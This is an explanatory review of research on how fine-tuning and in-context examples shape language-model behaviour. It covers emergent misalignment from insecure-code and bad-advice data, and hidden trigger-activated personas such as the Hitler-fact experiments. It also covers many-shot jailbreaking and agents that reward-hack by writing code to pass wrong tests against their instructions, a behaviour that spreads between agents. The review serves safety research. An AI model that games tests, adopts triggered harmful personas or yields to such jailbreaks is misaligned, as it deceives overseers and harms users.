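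The training objectives explain the difference. SFT trains the model to reproduce the answers it sees, so a perfect fit to a balanced set gives each answer a 50% probability, whatever the model did before. DPO trains the model to change its odds relative to the starting model. In a simple case with two possible answers, a perfect fit would give

new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the fraction of comparisons that favour the Democratic answer and β is again the price of moving. With balanced comparisons, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the old odds don't change. A model that gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time would continue to do so, however many balanced comparisons it received. To bring it back to 50%, the Republican answer would have to win 90% of the comparisons if β were 1, or about 55% if β were 0.1.

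GRPO can have more trouble still, because a model that almost never gives the Republican answer gets few chances to be rewarded for it. This probably explains why no mixture of opinions could restore an even balance for some of the starting copies when training included GRPO.

Models kept traces of their first preference even after training had reversed it. Liu and colleagues took models that had leaned Democratic from the start and models that had started Republican and later switched, and trained both on Republican answers. The two groups had answered the survey similarly beforehand, much as Lu and colleagues' copies had refused at similar rates. Among models that had gone through three stages of training, the Republican training changed 28% of the Democratic answers in the consistent models and 83% in those that had switched.

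The preferences also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 ordinary questions from each of three tests, including GSM8K's word problems. They then trained smaller models on these answers, a process called distillation. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' political, religious or educational leanings in every combination the researchers tried, although the training data contained no opinion questions.

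### When later training overrides a prior

Many of the priors in Tice and Bhatia's experiments survived training, but that training hardly addressed them, so their survival doesn't show that priors are hard to change. When Bhatia and Liu's teams trained on examples that directly opposed the model's existing opinions, the training often produced large changes, and a second round of SFT could erase the visible preference.

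Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that a value one model had learned faded during later training that did not oppose it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following, the advantage disappeared. But the documents contained only about 5 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Tice and colleagues added throughout training, and they came after the model had finished pretraining. A tendency learned so late and from so little data may be much easier to lose than one the model has had since early in pretraining.

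Minder and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to a lack of relevant feedback, because their post-training did address the values in question. Nobody has yet tested whether more post-training, or post-training on a wider range of situations, would remove the advantage of adding those values early.

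## Small data sets that change behaviour broadly

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model lost its advantage in compassionate reasoning after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. If behaviour learned from human feedback is as easy to lose, the influence of that feedback may not last, because developers often continue training a model and customers adapt it to their own tasks. A small data set can also change behaviour far outside its own subject.

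### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training sends a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They treat the model as a compression program, because text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. A model trained on several data sets has to compress all of them with limited capacity, and it saves the most space by favouring the largest.

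Their theorem covers a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller third set. It compares how fast the model's compression of the first two changes as the third one grows. If the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set, then

rate of change for alignment set = constant × k × rate of change for pretraining set

If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and aligned on 100 million, the ratio k is 10,000. Training on the third data set would then disturb the model's fit to the alignment data thousands of times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

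The proof assumes that the three sets differ enormously in size and are statistically independent. It also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed curve (a Pareto distribution) in each set, which Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation. The theorem describes a model trained on all three sets together, so it ignores their order, although the most recent data may have an outsized effect in practice. Ji and colleagues define their measure so that a higher value means better compression, but then interpret a rise as a loss. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that the fit to a small data set changes easily than that it gets worse.

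Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their text became less positive faster, and by a larger amount, during training on the negative reviews. The decline then slowed, which they take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained state. The same pattern appeared when the negative reviews came first.

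Among Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first. The researchers also compared copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of training, and the copies trained on more text fell faster at first too. But larger and longer-trained models may simply be more sample-efficient, learning more from each negative review. That would produce the same faster fall without any pull towards pretraining.

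In another test, Ji and colleagues tried to measure that pull by saving three successive copies of a model during fine-tuning and training them on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later copy trained on an earlier copy's answers than when an earlier copy trained on a later copy's. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses also came from different texts, so the lower loss may only mean that its text was easier to predict.

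### The rebound account

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, follow the probability S that a model gives a good reply, and calculate how one step of SFT changes it. In a simple case, where each reply is a single token and training on one doesn't affect similar ones,

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

drive = Σ p(a − b)

rebound = (1 − S) Σ b² − S Σ a²

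Here p is the probability of each reply in the new training data, a is its probability among the model's good replies, and b is its probability among the bad ones. The drive is positive if the new data look more like the model's good replies than its bad ones. The rebound depends only on the model's existing behaviour.

Suppose 90% of a model's replies are good, and its bad replies are spread evenly over ten wordings. If every good reply has the same wording, the rebound is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89. If the good replies are also spread evenly over ten wordings, the rebound is only 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08. Narrow training should therefore be easier to reverse than varied training. The rebound acts only during training, and the drive would cancel it if the new data matched the model's current replies exactly.

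Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model towards some behaviour and then away from it. The models quickly returned to their original behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted, and misaligned behaviour disappeared as readily as good behaviour. They also varied the training sets, from one fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost the behaviour faster from the same starting level, even when the later training was unrelated to it. More generally, small amounts of further training, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals.

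In a third stage, the researchers repeated the original training on copies whose scores had returned to about the starting level. The longer the first stage had been, the faster these copies relearned. Earlier training can therefore leave a trace after its visible effect has gone. The same happened in Liu and colleagues' models, which had switched political leanings.

Both accounts predict that a small later data set can quickly reverse earlier training, whether good or bad. They differ on what behaviour the model then moves towards. Ji and colleagues describe a return to pretrained behaviour, which alignment pretraining is meant to improve. In Huang and colleagues' simple formula, the rebound contains no pretraining data and pushes against whatever the model currently favours. Huang and colleagues' theory covers only SFT on limited data, and they could not measure the two forces directly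 in a real model.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for a flaw and the answers didn't mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The original team called this emergent misalignment.

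Most of the model's answers were still normal. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the difference suggests a selection effect, so 6% is the safer estimate.

The original team also trained models on two control data sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is especially informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code, but for requests that explained why it was wanted.

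In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
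| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, by 11 and 5 points, so some of their decline came from fine-tuning in general.

Many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs. Across all the models, the effect was stronger in larger ones. Size can't be the whole explanation, because *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original team found one of its clearest effects in a Qwen programming model with 32 billion parameters.

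Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies saved during training. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the programming task before the wider change was detectable. In one run, the largest model reached that level after 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples. Stopping there would have avoided most of the harm. However, a copy counted as safe if the test found no statistically significant difference, so the test could have missed a small difference.

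Training on bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned, just as training on bad code can. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI wrote sets of 6,000 questions and answers on subjects including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

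Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, but this training still caused broad misalignment. They suggest that this kind of behaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

### Ninety harmless facts

Small data sets can change behaviour broadly without containing anything harmful. In experiments on what they called weird generalization, published in December 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about a person's life and tastes, with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. Each answer also fits many other people, so only the combination identifies Hitler. The team mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples, so the 90 made up less than 3% of the set.

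The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a new prompt included it, the model often gave its name as Hitler and expressed Hitler's political views, even though the training answers contained no politics. Without the instruction, it behaved normally. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way gave Hitler's name 31% of the time. In Qureshi's interview, Evans says the method also worked with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text.

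The model must have learned Hitler's politics in pretraining, since ninety answers could not teach them. The answers only had to indicate which of the many people in its pretraining data they described. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

### A change of character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for all these results. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what this character is like, because some characters are more likely than others to give that answer to that prompt.

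One account of this change applies Bayes' rule to the characters a model could be playing. Suppose a helpful assistant would leave an unrequested security flaw in one answer in 100, and a malicious one would do so in half its answers. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50, and four multiply them by about 6 million, so an ideal Bayesian learner would need only a handful of examples. Real models trained on thousands of examples still answered most questions normally, so the account describes the direction of the change better than its size.

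The rule also suggests why the change is so broad. A programmer who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would explain the examples as well as a thoroughly malicious one, so the prior determines which is more probable. In Qureshi's interview, Evans argues that the narrow saboteur is a strange personality that hardly appears in pretraining text, which makes the generally bad character more probable.

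Wang and colleagues studied the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks it into millions of separate features. They found the features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one. The feature with the most control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features represented sarcasm. The reasoning models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" before giving a harmful answer.

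In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and weakening one in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This links the features to pretraining text, although removing such stories and pretraining the model again would be a stronger test.

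Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding features from pretraining than features that post-training creates, which would make the evidence for this account look too favourable. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the wider misalignment appeared later than the insecure code, as if the models had first learned a narrow habit. If a change of character had caused the insecure code, the two should have appeared at about the same time.

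Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray different characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after secure code. The answers also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. Most of that inconsistency appeared after secure code too, so ordinary fine-tuning caused much of it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain what assistants do.

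### The same answers in a different frame

If training examples work as evidence about a character, a different explanation for the same answers should change what the model learns. Researchers have tested this with inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then remove that instruction after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. Wichers and colleagues got a similar result in a separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation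 Prompting*, after training a model on playful, brief answers to about 1,700 instructions. Asking for brevity during training made the model almost as playful as ordinary training did, but it learned almost none of the brevity.

Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broad misalignment nearly disappeared. A prompt about subtle errors in the code also reduced the misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. The effect therefore depended on the meaning of the added instruction.

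One explanation is that the instruction makes the answers less surprising. If it raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 99%, the information in such an answer falls from 6.6 bits to about 0.01, which leaves little for training to change. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, worked less well.

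The persona account gives a compatible explanation. Writing insecure code that nobody requested is evidence of malice, while writing it when a user wants it for a class is evidence of helpfulness. Marks and colleagues compare the second case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

However, inoculated models often still show the unwanted behaviour when the prompt contains a cue for it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without an instruction in the test prompt, most of these models rarely or never gave Hitler's name, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the inoculation instruction. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

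The original educational control, in which the requests had a legitimate purpose, had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the educational requests. In GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.

### Content against quantity

The insecure, secure and educational sets were about the same size, so quantity can't explain why only the insecure set caused misalignment in ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues found similar evidence when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if the prompt asked for a format resembling code. Raising the share to 90% increased the rate only to 25.0%. When the prompt didn't ask for that format, the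 rate stayed below 0.4% for every mixture.

The amount of data still has some effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, wrong health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75%. Schreiber and Goldstein's models often became misaligned only after they had learned most of the programming task and trained on further examples of the same kind. But these thresholds depend on the subject, so the number of examples alone would not predict them.

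Sample efficiency makes both intended and unintended lessons easier to learn. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned even though nothing in the data was harmful. A reviewer checking each example separately for dangerous content would have approved them all. Training on popular tastes did not cause misalignment.

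Human feedback can also teach a model things that raters didn't intend. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep some instructions confidential. Raters could reward it for claiming that it doesn't know the instructions or for saying that it can't share them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the lie would make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, even though the raters meant to teach discretion.

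### Small corrective sets

Good examples can also change behaviour quickly. Wang and colleagues started with the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, lowered the score to 0.5%. The damage from a small bad data set therefore need not be permanent. The result also fits the rebound account, in which a misaligned state is as easy to reverse as an aligned one.

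On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice continued to write insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of bad behaviour to other areas, rather than the insecure coding that it spread from.

Even larger corrective sets may leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, after which almost none of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. With the code-like format, the rate was 0.41%, or about one answer in 240. That is a large improvement, but Evans argues that even one seriously misaligned answer in 1,000 could harm many people when a billion use a model. Huang and colleagues found that corrected models became misaligned again unusually fast when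 trained on the bad data again.

These corrections restored good behaviour that someone had disrupted. They don't show that a few examples could establish it in a model that never had it. Evans expects the effects of narrow training in ethical behaviour to spread to other subjects too, but points out that developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour, while there are many ways to be bad.

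A developer also has to know what to correct. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who didn't know about the recipes and saw only the standard test results would have no reason to write corrective examples about the sea.

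## Experiments with examples in the prompt

In the fish-recipe experiment, a few words about a fishing trip triggered a tendency that the model had learned in fine-tuning. A prompt can also change a model's behaviour without such fine-tuning. The weights stay the same and the effect normally ends with the conversation, but it can be large.

### How a few examples set the task

Suppose a prompt has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". On its own, the last line could just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". The first two lines make a nationality the most likely continuation, even though the prompt contains no instruction to name one.

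*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made this method, called few-shot prompting, widely known. Adapting a model to a new task had typically required fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

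Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue for recognition. A document usually keeps to some pattern, such as a biography that gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which pattern it is reading, and it does the same with a prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

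The sum is over all the tasks, or patterns, that the model learned in pretraining, and the examples change the weight of each. If the odds that a text is a list of nationalities start at 1 to 99, and each example is ten times as likely in such a list as elsewhere, the odds are about even after two examples and about 100 to 1 after four.

A prompt that lists examples differs from ordinary text, since a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model still converges on the best answer as examples accumulate, provided that each example gives more evidence about the task than the unusual format takes away. The proof assumes that the model learned the task in pretraining, so the examples only help identify it. It also assumes that text comes from a random process much simpler than real writing.

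Real models may only approximate Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, under which a Bayesian learner's current forecast equals the average forecast it expects to make after seeing the next example.

### Random labels and reversed labels

If examples mostly help a model recognise a task, correct labels may not matter much. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models prompts with 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging sentiment, then replaced the labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. The examples helped mainly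 by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out.

Random labels are a weak test, though. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones will be right, so they support neither the usual meaning of "positive" nor the reverse, and even a perfect Bayesian learner would rely on its prior. Labels that are all wrong do provide evidence against the prior, and they did more harm to some of the models Min and colleagues tested, lowering one model's classification score by nearly 10 points.

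Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels on all the examples in the prompt, 16 per class, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing every answer.

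A larger model presumably associates "positive" more strongly with its usual meaning, so its prior should be harder to overcome. If it reverses its answers anyway, each example must be having a larger effect. This suggests that prompts have more influence on larger models. Another experiment in the same paper supports this. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, so that only the examples could show what they meant, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones.

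Size isn't the only influence. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of PaLM versions that were also trained on written instructions never fell clearly below 50%. This post-training had made them better at learning the meaning of "foo" and "bar" but less likely to reverse the meaning of a familiar word.

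Later tests on small models give conflicting results on how far examples with reversed labels can change their answers. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on film reviews, against 92.5% with correct ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot reverse their labels, citing an "override rate" of zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it is always zero. Just eight reversed examples lowered the model's accuracy to about chance, and it fell further with each increase in their number.

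Other results suggest that with more examples, the models might have fully learned the reversed labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned to follow reversed labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn reversed labels on some tasks. None of these results shows whether the trend with size continues in today's frontier models.

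### Three examples in place of post-training

Examples can also make a base model behave like an assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by measuring how much post-training changes what a model writes. For each token in replies from post-trained models, they checked what the base model would have written in its place. The base model's most likely token was the same in 77.7% of positions, and the token used was among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to warnings and refusals.

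The share of tokens that post-training changes can understate its influence. The base model saw everything the post-trained model had already written, so once a reply began with an apology, the base model could easily continue the refusal. One changed token at the start may determine whether a harmful request gets an answer. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety, while the version trained with human feedback scored 5.00.

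Lin and colleagues then replaced post-training with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing a description of a good assistant and three carefully written example replies. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' replies from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt and 4.44 after fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 after training with human feedback. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower with the prompt (4.33) than after training with human feedback (4.47).

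People still shaped the behaviour of the prompted models. One of the three examples answers a question about torturing a friend who stole money, and someone had to decide what a good answer was. URIAL greatly reduces human input, but what remains has a large effect. Lin and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the same prompt on more models. It used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

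| Base model | With the URIAL prompt | After the developer's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study, scored nearly as high with the prompt as after post-training, but Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 scored more than two points lower with the prompt. Much of the gap came from the second turn, where Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 with the prompt and 8.51 after post-training. All three URIAL examples are single exchanges, and adding a second turn to each raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding a few dialogues had similarly helped LIMA.

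Some of URIAL's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues generated text rather than from its examples. They always took the most probable next token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no prompt, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Adding more examples improved scores at first, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30.

For open-ended replies, the match between question and answer mattered far more than Min and colleagues' results would suggest. When Zhao and colleagues took a prompt with six examples and moved each answer to the next question, Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. If a task has only two possible labels, a model can guess the correct ones from its prior. Six mismatched open-ended replies may instead serve as evidence that the assistant in the prompt ignores the question.

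The developers had trained their versions on far more data than any prompt could hold, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. For Mistral, the two methods gave almost identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning was better on second turns for both models, although none of the examples had a second turn.

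### A lower prior or slower updating

Post-training could make a model resist a harmful prompt in two ways. It could lower the prior probability of the harmful behaviour, or it could make the model learn less from each example of it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, separate the two by fitting a curve to the probability that a model gives the next example after seeing n others. In its simplest form, with two competing behaviours, the curve follows from

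odds after n examples = prior odds × (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

P⁺ is the probability of an example if the first behaviour is correct, P⁻ is its probability if the second is correct, and K is a fitted number that measures how efficiently the model learns from each example.

Suppose the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, each example is four times as likely under compliance as under refusal, and K is 1. If the prior probability of compliance is 10%, two examples are enough to make it the more likely behaviour. If post-training cuts the prior to 0.01%, it takes seven. Cutting the prior a thousandfold adds only five examples, because each one multiplies the odds of compliance by four. Slower updating would give much better protection. With K at 0.1 and the prior at 0.01%, it would take 67 examples.

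Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but the model still adopted it when given enough examples. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this weakness by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. Wei and colleagues gave both versions of PaLM the same number of reversed labels, so the post-trained version's resistance could similarly have come from a stronger prior that more examples would eventually overcome.

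The evidence that post-training changes only the prior is weak. In small models trained on artificial text, DPO also changed the probabilities the model gave to examples within each task. Arora and colleagues suggest that Llama's instruction training may have been too small, relative to its pretraining, to change more than the prior. Formulas with no Bayesian interpretation also fitted the real models' curves about as well, so the fitted "prior" may not correspond to anything inside the model.

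### The same facts in prompts and in weights

A model can draw different conclusions from the same text depending on whether it reads it in a prompt or trains on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, such as which film a fictional director had made. For some of these fictional people, the training text always gave the name before the description. After fine-tuning, the model could almost never pick the right name from the description. With the whole data set in its prompt, it was nearly always right.

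The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. One used a web of facts about imaginary categories, with made-up words so that pretraining couldn't help. Fine-tuned models had some ability to reverse these facts, perhaps because they could also work out the answer from related facts. Prompting still did better on reversals and simple deductions, but had little advantage when the text had given only one fact about a category.

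Lampinen and colleagues closed most of these gaps by having a model draw inferences from the text in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often did better than prompting. For oversight, this suggests that a model may apply a written rule more flexibly when the rule is in its prompt than when it has only trained on the rule, unless the training also spells out what the rule implies. But prompting isn't always more flexible. Fine-tuning carried over better to second turns in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and in emergent misalignment it spread bad behaviour much too widely.

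### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly read one another's work, so the examples in a prompt may come from other models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified, and not to write code to fit particular tests. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass.

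When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, where each submission was marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures come from live teams, where a problem that led one agent to cheat could also have led its teammates to cheat. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record. Raising it from zero to one increased cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was probably high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any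 cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this.

The example could act as permission to cheat or as a demonstration of how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed the record around it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But the code had an effect even without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters.

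Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the honest agents posted warnings, the rate three rounds later was 12% instead of 30%.

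Something similar has happened outside a controlled experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs in a system that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that it is still unclear how strong such influence is. In one incident, agents probably found the message board where others shared exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

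### Oversight that ends before release

Vaid's agents had the same weights whether they cheated or followed the rule. Testing GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have shown a low rate of cheating, and reviewing its training data would not have revealed what code its teammates would submit. Human feedback during training affects how a model responds to what it reads later, but the raters don't choose that text. If larger models also learn more from each example, a few lines in a shared file could influence their behaviour more than that of smaller models.

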